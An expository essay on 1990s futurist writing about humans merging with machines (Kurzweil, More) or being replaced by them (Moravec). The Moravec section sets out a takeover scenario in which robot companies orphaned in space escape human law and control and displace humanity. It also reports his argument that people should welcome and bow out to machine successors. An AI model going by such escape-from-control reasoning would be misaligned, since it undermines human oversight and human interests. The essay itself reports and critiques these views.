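# Merging with machines or being replaced by them: two endings in the futurist writing of the 1990s

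## Two endings for humanity in the futurist books of the 1990s

On 1 April 2000, several hundred people attended a free public symposium at Stanford University called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised it to discuss recent books that forecast machines would become more intelligent than people during the twenty-first century. The books described two possible outcomes for humanity. People might join with the machines, at first through devices in the brain and later by moving their minds into computers. Or machines might replace people, much as children take the place of their parents.

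The official announcement, which the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (2000), lists four main speakers. Ray Kurzweil had developed a reading machine for the blind and a line of electronic keyboards. Hans Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University. Bill Joy had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. John Holland had invented genetic algorithms, programs that solve problems by a simulated form of natural selection. The four panellists were Ralph Merkle, a specialist in nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules); Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*; the radio astronomer Frank Drake; and John Koza, who had invented genetic programming.

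An audience member who put the crowd at 700 to 800 recalled in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000) that Hofstadter admitted he had deliberately chosen an unbalanced panel. He had picked people who already assumed that systems other than brains might be sentient, or at least mimic sentience, because he did not want to spend the afternoon on whether a machine could be conscious. By the same account, his real question was "Who will be 'we' in '93?", where '93 meant 2093, 2493 or any later year ending in 93.

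That wording is more careful than the symposium's title, because anyone who asks whether robots will replace humanity assumes that everyone knows who counts as human. Kurzweil had already raised this difficulty in the prologue to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He wrote that human beings would lose their place as the most intelligent entities on the planet before 2100, then took the statement back because its truth "depends on how we define human".

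Moravec spoke after both Kurzweil and Joy. He answered Joy at some length and then, according to the transcript at organism.earth, told the audience that "essentially Ray has said everything I probably would have said". The one exception he made was how machines would become intelligent. Kurzweil expected engineers to study the brain and copy its workings, while Moravec expected them to start with simple mobile robots and add abilities in roughly the order that animals evolved them. Moravec listed no disagreement with Kurzweil about what would become of people.

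The remark was a courtesy from a speaker in a hurry and is weak evidence on its own. But Moravec then mentioned "full downloads" of human minds as one way to escape engineered diseases, in which people would "basically just become non-biological". Moravec is now associated with the idea that robots will replace people, yet here he also proposed, in passing and as a health precaution, that people become machines. The open quarrel that afternoon was over whether to limit dangerous technologies, as Joy wanted, or to develop them before anyone else did, as Merkle wanted.

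### The books and the forecast they shared

Two books had prompted the meeting, Kurzweil's and Moravec's *Robot* (1999). Moravec's argument was the older, having first appeared in *Mind Children* (1988). The title is his name for intelligent machines, which he considered humanity's cultural offspring, though not its genetic offspring. Reviewing *Robot* for the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, Tom Easton (1999), in *The Reference Library*, recalled that in the earlier book Moravec had both proposed transferring human minds into computers within about fifty years and speculated that machine intelligence would replace biological intelligence.

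In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge published *Technological Singularity*, an essay on the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He expected automation to reach higher and higher levels of work, and he also considered intelligence amplification, or raising human intelligence by linking people to computers. Moravec wrote further essays in 1993 and 1994 and finished *Robot* in May 1998. Reviews began that autumn, and Kurzweil's book followed early in 1999. In a *Wired* essay published shortly before the Stanford meeting, Joy pleaded for giving up the most dangerous lines of research. In October 2000 Carnegie Mellon held its own conference with Kurzweil, Moravec and, by recorded interview, Joy. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) reported that the main dispute there was whether intelligent machines would do people's bidding or destroy them.

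Kurzweil and Moravec both forecast that computers would match the human brain within a few decades. Kurzweil predicted that computers would reach the brain's memory capacity and speed around 2020. He added that capacity alone would not produce intelligence, since the machine would also need the brain's organisation, or some substitute for it.

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Much of what the retina does is detect edges and motion, which computer vision programs can also do. He calculated that these programs would need about 1,000 MIPS, or a billion instructions per second, to match the retina. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he wrote that the brain is 100,000 times larger than the retina, which makes it equivalent to about 100 million MIPS. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that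 cheap machines would offer that much power in the 2020s.

For this calculation, Moravec assumed that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does, and that efficient programs can stand in for groups of neurons. He acknowledged the second assumption at Stanford, where he said that anyone who simulated the brain neuron by neuron, as Kurzweil might, would get a larger number. In 1993 he had estimated the whole brain at ten trillion operations per second, a tenth of his later figure.

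Moravec's dates moved too, as he acknowledged in the preface to *Robot*, posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*. In 1978 he had thought that a crash programme might produce humanlike performance in as little as ten years. In 1988 he expected it in forty years on ten-thousand-dollar computers, and in 1998 he again expected it in forty years, but on thousand-dollar computers. These changes do not refute the forecast, but they show that the arithmetic only loosely constrained the date. Some colleagues rejected the forecast altogether. At the Carnegie Mellon conference, Raj Reddy, the founder of the university's Robotics Institute, said that none of it would happen because society would not pay billions of dollars for robots that exceed human abilities.

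### Neural implants and uploading

Futurists who expected people to merge with machines relied on two technologies. One was the neural implant, a device in the brain or nerves that exchanges signals with a computer. Kurzweil's example from the 1990s was a French treatment for Parkinson's disease. A surgeon permanently implants an electrode in a small region of the brain that the disease has made overactive, and wires it to a control unit in the patient's chest. Doctors can program the unit by radio and turn it on and off. Patients who had been rigid got up and walked when the current was on, but their symptoms came back at once when it was turned off. Kurzweil forecast implants that would go further and improve the senses, memory and reasoning of healthy people.

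Uploading means copying or moving the organisation of a person's brain into a computer that then runs as that person's mind. Writers of the period often called it "downloading". In Kurzweil's version, a scanner maps every nerve cell in the brain, all the connections between cells, and the chemical contents of the junctions. Engineers then re-create all of this on a computer designed to simulate neurons. They would need to know how small pieces of brain tissue handle information, but would not need to understand the brain's overall design. Kurzweil thought it would become feasible early in the twenty-first century to scan a brain by destroying it one thin slice at a time, and possible by about 2050 to scan a living brain without harm.

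He also described a more modest use for the same scanner. Researchers could sample each region of the brain just enough to work out its methods, and then build improved versions of those methods into new machines. This is easier to engineer, but the difference matters greatly for the fate of humanity. A complete copy of a person's brain has at least some claim to be that person, whereas a machine built on general principles from many brains has no claim to be anyone who lived before, however human it seems.

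In Kurzweil's account, implants are a step towards uploading. People would begin with what he called "partial porting", replacing ageing memory circuits and extending their reasoning through implants, and would move their whole minds to computers later in the century.

### Four questions that separate merger from replacement

Merger here means an ending in which people become partly or wholly machine and are said to live on as the same people. Replacement means an ending in which separately built machines take humanity's place, whether or not some humans survive. Four questions help to classify a scenario.

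| Question | Merger | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Who is alive at the end? | People who have become partly or wholly machine | Machines, perhaps with some humans beside them |
| Are they the same people as before? | Yes, according to those who forecast it | No; at most they are heirs |
| Who holds power? | The enhanced and the uploaded | The machines, even if they look after people |
| Who chose it? | Individuals, one operation at a time | Those who build and buy the machines |

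A scenario can describe replacement even if humans survive. In the synopsis he posted as *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec expected that people could probably arrange "a comfortable retirement before we fade away". Humans would be alive and well cared for during that retirement, but the future would belong to machines outside their control.

The two endings differ most on whether a person's identity survives in the machine, which is also the hardest difference to check. Kurzweil imagined a man who has his brain scanned and then meets the mind created from the scan in a computer. It remembers growing up in Brooklyn and walking into the scanner, and insists that it is him. The man, who is still standing there, grants that it has his memories and personality but calls it an impostor. Kurzweil thought there were strong arguments on both sides. Anyone who agrees with the man must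 conclude that in a world full of uploads, the original people have died.

The two endings are more alike in who holds power than one would expect from their names. Kurzweil forecast that by 2099 people without implants would be unable to converse meaningfully with people who had them. Those who declined to merge would then have roughly as little power as all of humanity has in a replacement scenario.

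Both accounts are weakest on choice. Moravec told the Stanford audience that the possibility of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero", since a company that makes one process slightly better grows at the expense of its rivals. He recalled a slogan from American industry in the 1980s: "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate." Kurzweil wrote that human minds would move into computers "gradually but inexorably". Neither man described a point at which humanity as a whole would decide, so the last row of the table shows only whose small decisions would add up to the result.

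### Authors who held both views

Few of these writers predicted only one of the two endings. In the summary of *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec wrote that, "depending on your point of view", humanity would have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new. He repeated the sentence in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). The 1993 essay also introduced his "Exes", beings who would spread through space after leaving Earth. Some are former humans who have turned themselves into machines, and others are former companies, run by robots, that have outlived their owners. He wrote that the differences in their origins blur as the two kinds trade designs. By the definitions above, his Exes are products of both merger and replacement.

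Kurzweil's scenario also mixes merging with replacement, though he drew less attention to this. He forecast that by 2099 software-based humans would far outnumber those who still thought with neurons. He also expected machine intelligences derived from extended models of human intelligence to claim to be human. But a model of human intelligence in general is not a copy of any person, so such a machine is a new mind unless it also continues a particular person's mind. A world with many of these new minds is partly a world of replacement, even if they call themselves human.

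Kelly also took something from each side. In *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, his answer to the symposium's question, which he posted on The Technium, he accepted Moravec's description of robots as children whom their parents must eventually let go. But he thought robots were unlikely to replace people, because new species seldom displace old ones and usually find their own niches. He thought people were "far more likely to redefine" themselves than to disappear.

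Merger and replacement are therefore tendencies within these books, and readers can disagree about which one a scenario describes. Kurzweil presented his future as one in which human beings carry on in a better medium. In a 2008 interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, Hofstadter said that the same future "certainly would spell the end of human life".

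## The case for merging with machines

Kurzweil made the fullest argument of the 1990s for merging in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Computing power had grown exponentially for a century, and he expected the growth to continue. He predicted that engineers would meanwhile scan the brain and copy its methods. Doctors would implant devices built on those methods in sick people, then in healthy ones, and people would keep adding them until little of their thinking took place in neurons. Eventually, a mind would be software that could use any body or none.

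### Accelerating returns in computing

In chapter 1 Kurzweil proposed a "law of accelerating returns", which held that order increases exponentially in any evolutionary process, so the time between important events grows shorter. By order he meant "information that fits a purpose". Doubling the size of a telephone directory adds information but not order, whereas a genetic change that helps an organism survive adds order. He thought evolution speeds up because it builds on its earlier inventions. DNA gave living things a record of successful designs that later experiments could start from. Kurzweil regarded technology as a continuation of the same process, with written knowledge in place of genes. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by the 1990s computers were working out many details of the next generation's design.

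Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy with each of 49 calculating machines from 1900 to 1998. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the late 1990s. The machines used five technologies in turn: mechanical parts, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Most people knew only the last part of this trend, called Moore's law after Intel's Gordon Moore, who observed that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip about every two years. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2020, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms thick. He thought another technology would then take over, such as chips with many layers of circuits, computers that use light, or circuits made from tiny carbon tubes.

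Kurzweil anticipated the objection that exponential trends usually stop, as when rabbits in a new country multiply until they meet a predator or run out of room. He replied that an evolutionary process needs only two resources, its own growing order and the disorder around it, and that both are "essentially without limit". His chart is a better argument than this reply, because growth that continued through four changes of technology might well continue through a fifth. But computers also need factories, energy and buyers, and a law that leaves these out cannot show that the growth will last another hundred years.

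### Matching the brain and copying its methods

In chapter 6 Kurzweil estimated the computing capacity of the brain. He assumed 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at every connection:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

In 1997, $2,000 bought enough neural-network chips, whose circuits loosely imitate neurons, to perform about 2 billion connection calculations per second. If this speed doubled every year, it would match the brain's by 2020, after twenty-three doublings. Kurzweil thought an ordinary personal computer, which is less suited to such work, would take until 2025.

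His figure for the brain is 200 times Moravec's 100 million MIPS, yet the two men's dates are close together. When capacity doubles every year, a factor of 200 adds less than eight years. The forecast therefore depends much more on the rate of growth than on the estimate for the brain. If each doubling had taken two years, the same twenty-three doublings would have ended in 2043.

Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing after it matched one human brain. He calculated that a personal computer would match the brains of a small village by 2030, those of the United States population by 2048 and a trillion human brains by 2060.

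Kurzweil wanted to turn this capacity into intelligence by learning from the brain itself, and some of the work had begun. The company Synaptics had built a vision chip that copied the early stages of sight in mammals. At the Weizmann Institute in Israel, Amiram Grinvald had developed an optical scanner that could pick out features smaller than fifty microns, though only in a thin layer near the brain's surface. Kurzweil thought small samples would be enough, because the circuits within any one region of the brain are highly repetitive.

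Kurzweil compared the task of scanning the brain to the Human Genome Project. At the speed of 1991, researchers would have needed thousands of years to read the human genetic code. They set a fourteen-year schedule anyway, because they expected their methods to get faster, and the project finished in 2003. The comparison is a fair answer to the objection that scanning is too slow, but it is less helpful on what to scan. Geneticists knew they were looking for a sequence of four chemical letters, while Kurzweil acknowledged that brain researchers would still have to find out which features of a neuron matter for thought. He mentioned hundreds of neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between neurons) and mechanisms that differ between brain regions.

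Kurzweil expected that once a machine reached the human level, it would "necessarily roar past it". Electronic circuits were already a million times faster than neurons, and machines can copy their knowledge. He returned to the point about copying in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), observing that someone who has learned French cannot download it to a friend.

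Moravec could have accepted the argument so far, since it concerns only what machines will be able to do. Kurzweil's case for merging depends on what he expected people to do with the same technology.

### From treating illness to moving the mind

Chapter 6 describes the neural implants of the late 1990s. Apart from the electrodes for Parkinson's disease, the cochlear implant was the best established. It analyses sound much as the inner ear does, and about 10 percent of the formerly deaf people who had one could hold a conversation over an ordinary telephone. Joseph Rizzo of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues had developed an experimental retinal implant, a small solar-powered computer that communicated with the optic nerve. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biochemistry in Germany had connected silicon devices to neurons and used a computer to control the movements of a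 living leech.

The implants for patients only restored or replaced lost abilities. Kurzweil predicted that once implants could improve memory or reasoning, everyone would find them difficult to resist. Two years later, in *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) described a method that needed no surgery. Robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with neurons in billions of places, giving people far more than "one thin pipe" between their brains and the machines.

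In chapter 3 Kurzweil imagined a patient called Jack who merges with machines step by step. Jack gets a cochlear implant because his hearing is poor, then pays to switch on extra circuits in it that recognise speech sounds, bypassing the ageing circuits in his brain. He adds an implant that sharpens his vision and another that improves his memory but also brings back events he would rather have forgotten. His friends notice the improvements but recognise the same humour and silly grin. Eventually he can have his entire brain scanned and replaced with electronics, and keep a backup copy.

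The story is persuasive because it moves in small steps. A hearing device does not turn Jack into someone else, and no later operation differs enough from the one before it to mark the point at which he disappears. In chapter 7 Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to everyone. People would gradually connect their brains to machine intelligence until "the essence of our thinking has fully migrated" to the new equipment.

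Kurzweil thought the migrated mind would still want a body, because so much of what people think about concerns their bodies. Surgeons were already replacing hips, heart valves and arteries, and he expected genetic engineers to repair cells soon. But he believed biology could be improved only so far. He quoted Moravec, who had written that a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", since it would still be made of protein. Kurzweil's alternative was nanotechnology, which would rebuild the body's cells from stronger materials.

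This part of the plan is also the most dangerous. It would take trillions of tiny machines, and the only affordable way to make so many is to have them copy themselves. Kurzweil thought that careful engineering could make an accidental population explosion unlikely, though he admitted that his reassurances were "not entirely convincing". He worried more about people using such machines as weapons.

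If this succeeded, a mind would no longer need any particular body. It could appear in a virtual world, or form a temporary body from a swarm of microscopic robots. "We will be software, not hardware," he wrote in chapter 6. People would move their "mind file" to a better computer from time to time, as they already did with their documents.

### The forecasts for 2019, 2029 and 2099

Kurzweil gave dates for these changes in the last part of the book. The table lists his main forecasts from chapters 10, 11 and 12, with one figure for 2099 from chapter 6.

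| | 2019 | 2029 | 2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | $4,000 buys the capacity of one human brain | $1,000 buys the capacity of about 1,000 brains | One cent buys a billion times the capacity of all human brains |
| Machines' share of all computing capacity, brains included | More than 10% | More than 99% | No figure |
| Implants | Cochlear implants are common; few blind people use retinal implants | Cochlear implants are everywhere; implants for perception, memory and reasoning are becoming available | Nearly everyone who still thinks with neurons has implants |
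| Machine minds | People begin to take them as companions, teachers and lovers | They claim to be conscious, and most people believe them | They claim to be human and have basic rights |
| Human life | Most working adults spend most of their time learning | The population is about 12 billion and life expectancy about 120 years | Software-based humans vastly outnumber those with neurons |

The book gives two prices for a device equal to the brain in 2019. The summary on the contents page puts it at $1,000 and chapter 10 at $4,000, a difference of only two years of growth at Kurzweil's rate.

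Kurzweil's figures for the machines' share of computing imply that machines would overtake the combined capacity of all human brains in the early 2020s. In his 2001 essay he put the crossover at around 2030, estimating that the whole human race performs about 10²⁶ calculations per second and that this number would hardly change in fifty years while machines kept improving. On either date, machines pull ahead at about the time the first implants for memory and reasoning go on sale, so people would be starting to merge with machines that already exceeded them in computing capacity.

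The software-based majority of 2099 includes both uploaded people and new machine minds. In the forecast that opens chapter 12, Kurzweil did not estimate how many of each there would be.

His forecasts had changed little by 2008. In the Scientific American article he still expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by around 2020, and he thought engineers would have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. He predicted that $1,000 would buy the processing power of all human brains by 2055, and that humanity would "merge with our own technology" before the century ended.

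### Why merging seemed better than replacement

Kurzweil's argument for merging begins with a bleak view of competition. In chapter 1 he wrote that several human species and subspecies once made tools, and that only "the most clever and aggressive" survived. He saw a pattern in which the group with better technology comes to dominate, and remarked that this might not bode well for people once machines surpassed them. He also believed that economic competition made it impossible to stop building such machines. If he was right on both points, people who remain separate from the machines will lose to them, and the only alternative is to merge with them. In chapter 6 an imaginary reader, later named Molly, draws this conclusion, and Kurzweil agrees with her.

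People who merge would avoid defeat, and they also expect to keep their memories, friends and plans and to become more capable. Kurzweil thought that people who moved into computers might expand their memories a trillionfold and carry all human knowledge as an internal database. If machines replaced people instead, even kindly, the most people could hope for would be good care and some pride in their successors.

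People who merged with machines would also escape death. In chapter 6, Kurzweil argued that people die because their minds depend on hardware that wears out. A mind that exists as a file can move to new hardware, and it survives accidents if its owner makes regular backups. An owner who neglected them would have to load an old copy and repeat the recent past. Kurzweil expressed a doubt about this in the prologue, where he recalled an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which a gambler wins every game, grows tired of it and discovers that he is in hell. Death gives value to time, he wrote, and people probably lack the psychological capacity for all the good things ahead, although "that, however, might change as well".

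If people merge with machines as the machines develop, no separate species arises to compete with them. Kurzweil insisted that the arrival of intelligent machines was "not an alien invasion", since people had made computers as extensions of their own minds. In the Scientific American article he asked how a human brain enhanced a millionfold by implants would differ from a machine modelled on the brain and then improved, and he expected readers to find little or no difference.

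That question both supports and weakens his case. If merged humans and machines are alike, people who merge have nothing to fear from the machines. But a world of machines that were never people would then be much like a world of merged humans, which makes it harder to explain why anyone should prefer one to the other. The remaining reason is personal, since a woman who wants to be alive in 2099 has an interest in whether one of those minds is hers, however similar they all are.

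### Max More's advice to absorb each advance

Five weeks after the Stanford symposium, the philosopher Max More recommended the future that Kurzweil had forecast. More belonged to Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), dated 7 May, he replied to Joy's essay in *Wired*, complaining that Joy had written about Moravec's machines, which leave people behind, and had ignored Kurzweil's "thoroughly different (and more plausible) scenario". More described Moravec's future as an "apartheid of human and machine" and Kurzweil's as an integration of biology and technology.

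Max More agreed with both men that nobody could prevent the rise of nonbiological intelligence, and he argued that Joy's proposal to give up the research would fail. He took his own advice from business, where a dominant company can try to suppress a new invention or, as Microsoft and Cisco did, "embrace and extend" it. He wanted humanity to embrace and extend computing, arguing that the faster and more continuously people absorbed each advance, the smaller the risk that the technology would become uncontrollable. They would avoid "an us-versus-them situation" because the machines would "become part of us".

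This version is more practical than Kurzweil's because people can start at once. It includes sensors, displays and ordinary computers as well as devices that connect directly to the body, and More also wanted economic ties between the new technologies and existing organisations. But those ties keep people involved only if the organisations continue to need them. The broad definition also fits a company that absorbs every advance in automation and ends up with no human staff, like the former companies Moravec described, which robots run after the owners have gone.

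The comparison with Microsoft is weaker still. A large software company can absorb a rival's invention because it has more money and engineers than the rival, but More was recommending the strategy to people who would eventually face machines more intelligent than themselves. It could work only if they began while they still had the advantage, which may be why he stressed speed. He also did not think it would protect them completely. In the Extropy Institute essay, he accepted that less cautious developers would build dangerous systems and called for preventive measures against rogue artificial intelligence.

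More wanted to merge mainly for reasons other than safety. He wrote that he too worried about human extinction, but saw it happening every day, one person at a time. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that people excused only because it had always been with them. He also found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". Even if giving up the technologies had improved humanity's chances, he would not have thought it clearly right, because he valued knowledge and the effort to overcome human limits more than caution. He hoped that people would use the new technologies to alter their own emotions and remove inherited destructive tendencies.

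A reader can accept his argument about risk without sharing his desire for a longer and better life, or the reverse. Evidence against either one is not evidence against the other.

### What the case for merging assumes

Both men assumed that improvements in computing would reach people's heads about as fast as they reached free-standing machines. The history of implants gave some reason to doubt this. When Kurzweil wrote, European regulators had approved the implant for Parkinson's disease but American regulators had not, although it treated a severe illness and had produced dramatic results. By his own account, computers were doubling in power every year. A free-standing machine can use a new chip as soon as it is available, while an implant has to pass safety trials and may require surgery.

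Another difficulty is that neurons are slow, which limits how much an implant can help. In chapter 11, people in 2029 use implants that improve memory and perception, but they still need long study to learn anything because they cannot download knowledge. Machines by then learn on their own and share what they learn with one another.

Kurzweil's solution was to let the electronic part grow until it did nearly all the thinking. Suppose a woman has an implant with the same capacity as her brain, and the implant's capacity doubles every year, the rate Kurzweil assumed. The implant lets her keep pace with the machines, but after ten years it has 1,024 times the capacity of her neurons, which then supply about 0.1 percent of the total.

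The case for merging requires that the person who merges is still the same person afterwards. Kurzweil defended this with the pattern view, which holds that a person survives wherever the organisation of his or her mind continues, whatever it runs on. In chapter 3 he pointed out that the body constantly replaces its atoms, including those in brain cells. He compared a person to the pattern that water makes as it flows around rocks in a stream, which may last for years even though the water changes every moment. On this view, Jack survives the move to electronics because his pattern continues.

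Kurzweil stated the opposing argument just as clearly. In it, a technician scans Jack without harming him, builds the new Jack and then destroys the old one. Most people would say the technician has killed somebody. A scan that destroys Jack's brain while recording it has the same result in a single step, so Jack seems to die in that case too. Kurzweil observed that the old Jack, while waiting to be destroyed, might suddenly notice a flaw in the pattern view. Kurzweil did not settle whether the new Jack is the same person, although his promise of an end to death depends on it. The case for more modest implants does not, since a man with a better memory and an intact brain has plainly survived.

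The third assumption is that most people will want to merge. Kurzweil had some grounds for this, since patients welcomed implants that let them hear or walk. He expected healthy people to value better memories and longer lives just as highly. He compared regret for the biological brain to nostalgia for vinyl records, which had not stopped people from copying their music to digital formats. He foresaw opposition, including a growing neo-Luddite movement by 2009, but expected no effective resistance by 2029.

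Some people would merge to avoid the isolation that Kurzweil forecast for those without implants, so their decision to have the operation would not show much enthusiasm for becoming machines.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil thought that people who refused to merge would hardly notice the change. Machines would appear to them as "transcendent servants" and would meet all their material and emotional needs using a very small part of the machines' mental capacity. This is close to the comfortable retirement that Moravec expected for all of humanity. If most people declined to merge, most of humanity would still have been replaced, even if Kurzweil's technology worked exactly as he predicted.

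## The case for machines as successors

Hans Moravec expected intelligent machines on much the same schedule as Kurzweil did, but he expected most of the new intelligence to develop outside people's heads. In his account, engineers build robots to do useful work, the robots improve until they do all of it, and human beings retire. Some of the machines later move into space, where human law no longer reaches them, and evolve into beings that displace humanity. Moravec set this out in *The Age of Robots* in 1993 and reused the title for chapter 5 of *Robot*. Charles Platt interviewed him for *Wired* in *Superhumanism* (1995) and found him cheerful about all of it, including human extinction.

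### From household robots to a retired humanity

In the 1993 essay, Moravec forecast four generations of general-purpose robots, the first beginning in 2000 and each lasting about a decade. He compared their abilities to those of a reptile, a mammal, a primate and a human. The first generation would follow fixed programs, the second would learn from its mistakes, the third would rehearse tasks in a simulated world, and the fourth would reason. By around 2040, he told Platt, "there will be no job that people can do better than robots". People without wages could not buy what the robots made, so he wanted governments to tax the robot companies and pay out the money through social security, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He called the payment a pension because it would fund "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

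Moravec told Platt that the robots would begin by learning everything from human beings, and that "their goals and their methods will be imitations of ours". But a robot that had mastered a skill could send it to every other robot as easily as a file, so together they would soon know more than any person. He expected buyers to grow fond of their robots. A later model would explain, "because it loves you", why something its owner wanted to do was a bad idea.

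Moravec relied on law rather than affection to keep the companies in order. Only humans would vote, and he saw little reason for qualms about keeping superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could design a robot to enjoy its role. Legislators would write all of corporate law into each company's software, as a much longer version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws that forbid robots to harm people. The law would also break up companies that grew too large and require law-abiding companies to suppress any that broke it.

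Platt objected that this added a second set of rules for robots that broke the first, and that the system still looked unstable. Moravec agreed that it "is unstable" and said that designing the machines and their laws would be "the most important thing humanity ever does". The comfortable retirement therefore depends on people getting the rules right for companies more intelligent than they are.

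### How the machines escape control

In this account, the machines become independent without rebelling. High taxes on large and dangerous plants push companies off the Earth, and competition for customers drives them to run experiments too big or hazardous to do near people. A company sends a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where robots use local minerals and sunlight to build what they need, including more robots. At first the colony is a research division that sends its designs home. Then the parent company goes out of business, leaving the division unsupervised. Moravec described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

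The orphaned division still has its built-in laws, but they deal mainly with people and taxes, which it seldom encounters in the asteroid belt. It also keeps redesigning itself, with no voters to direct the changes. This route is believable because it requires only a bankruptcy, without anyone acting maliciously or breaking a rule. But it looks easier to block than Moravec allowed. He described properly designed companies as "happy to die to ensure their legality", so legislators could have required an orphaned division to shut itself down.

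In Moravec's account, machines in space compete, and one that falls behind its neighbours is "likely to be eaten", its materials, energy and ideas reused by others. He thought open warfare would be rare, because a third party could eat what was left of both sides. Machines would compete mostly through intelligence, making their parts smaller and turning raw material into better brains. In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he compared the robots at the outer edge to frontiersmen and those in the crowded interior to white-collar workers, who survive by having more interesting ideas than their neighbours. He expected the interior to become almost entirely computer eventually.

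Moravec told Platt that this region would also expand towards the Earth and that he did not think humanity would "last long under these conditions". He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". In his synopsis of *Robot*, he distinguished "tame" superintelligences, which people could persuade to support them "for a while", from the "wild" ones that would inherit the future.

### Why Moravec welcomed the succession

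In the synopsis, Moravec acknowledged that intelligent machines could fairly quickly "displace us from existence". He wrote that he was less alarmed than many people because he regarded the machines as humanity's progeny, "ourselves in more potent form".

Most of Moravec's argument rests on this comparison with children. As Easton explained it in his review, people's minds make them distinctively human, so the offspring of their minds are their children "in the more important sense". The machines would also take their first knowledge and aims from the people around them, somewhat as children do. In a passage that the publisher used to advertise *Robot*, Moravec wrote that they would "learn our skills, and share our goals and values". Parents generally hope their children will outdo them, and Moravec concluded that people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no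 longer contribute".

When Platt called this humanity's demise, Moravec rejected the word. He said robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. But parents die whether or not they have children, and their children are human too. Moravec's machines would displace a species that might otherwise have lasted for a very long time.

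Moravec told Platt that sooner or later "something big will come along that we cannot deal with", and he mentioned climatic shifts, an unstable sun, incurable diseases and a large meteor. Beings that could live anywhere would survive such disasters. This is a good reason to have some descendants who do not depend on the Earth, but it does not require handing the Earth over to them.

He also thought ordinary people would gain from the change while it lasted. He said evolution had fitted humans for villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, but they now lived among millions of strangers and did jobs as unnatural to them as circus tricks are to animals. If robots did the work, people could return to something like their old way of life. In the 1993 essay he argued that hunter-gatherers in a good location could feed themselves for days with an afternoon's fishing or berry-picking, so people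 were well prepared to be "idle rich". He pointed to Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, where oil money and foreign labour already did what robots would do everywhere.

Moravec also had a more personal reason. He complained to Platt that the human form "clearly isn't designed to be a scientist", because people live just long enough to start working things out before their brains deteriorate. He asked whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". He told Blair that as a child he was disappointed to realise he was not a robot. Platt reported furious attacks on Moravec by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the mathematician Roger Penrose.

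Moravec denied that he was forcing anything on people who disliked his future. He said they could choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learned, and later to one that claimed to be conscious. But he also said that progress is "inflicted on people" as evolution is, and that people like him had no more influence than "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". These statements are hard to reconcile. The choices he listed also concern only household robots, and buying one is not agreeing to let superintelligent machines live wild in the asteroid belt.

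His argument also has a problem with values. He argued that people should welcome the machines as heirs because they share human goals, but he also said the future belongs to the wild machines, which have left human direction behind. He answered this in *The Age of Robots*. Minds that constantly redesign themselves cannot foresee all the consequences, so they would keep some old principles as a "constitution" that they rarely changed. Former companies would probably retain much of corporate law. A reputation for decency would also be valuable among immortals with enormous memories, because they would refuse to deal with cheats.

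But he added that natural selection would remain "the final arbiter" and that the constitutions would slowly evolve. Human values would then survive among the machines only as long as they helped the machines survive.

### The escape clause

Moravec also wrote an ending in which people become machines. In high school he had already suggested replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts, and had asked at what point the humanness would disappear. *Mind Children* contained so much about people becoming machines that the Kirkus Reviews (1988) reviewer wrote that the robots "won't take over" and that Moravec had opted for symbiosis.

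By 1993 Moravec had worked out the legal terms on which a person could become a machine. He warned that someone who moved into an expandable robot body could become extremely powerful without internal restraint, because humans, unlike the robot companies on Earth, would not have the law built into them. If governments banned the conversion, some people would do it secretly, and he foresaw "very ugly confrontations" when the authorities found them. If governments allowed it freely, the converts might trample the planet, perhaps by accident.

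His compromise let people on Earth alter their biology for better health, looks, strength and intelligence and a longer life, as long as they stayed within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go beyond those limits, or to become a robot, had to use what he called a "radical escape clause".

The applicant would first renounce legal standing as a human being, losing the protection of the corporate police, the income that robot industries paid to everyone else, and the vote. The applicant would also have to leave the Earth. In exchange he or she would receive a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable homestead in space, and complete freedom to live there without help or interference from Earth. Moravec thought voters might permit "a small hedging of bets", in which one copy of the person stayed behind while another emigrated. Technicians would alter the mind of the copy that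 stayed so that it preferred staying.

In the space homesteads, the emigrants become Exes, as do companies that have outlived their owners. Former companies start with corporate law in their software, but former humans start with no mandatory law. This did not worry Moravec, who asked, "why choose to become a psychopath?" and expected former humans to stay decent.

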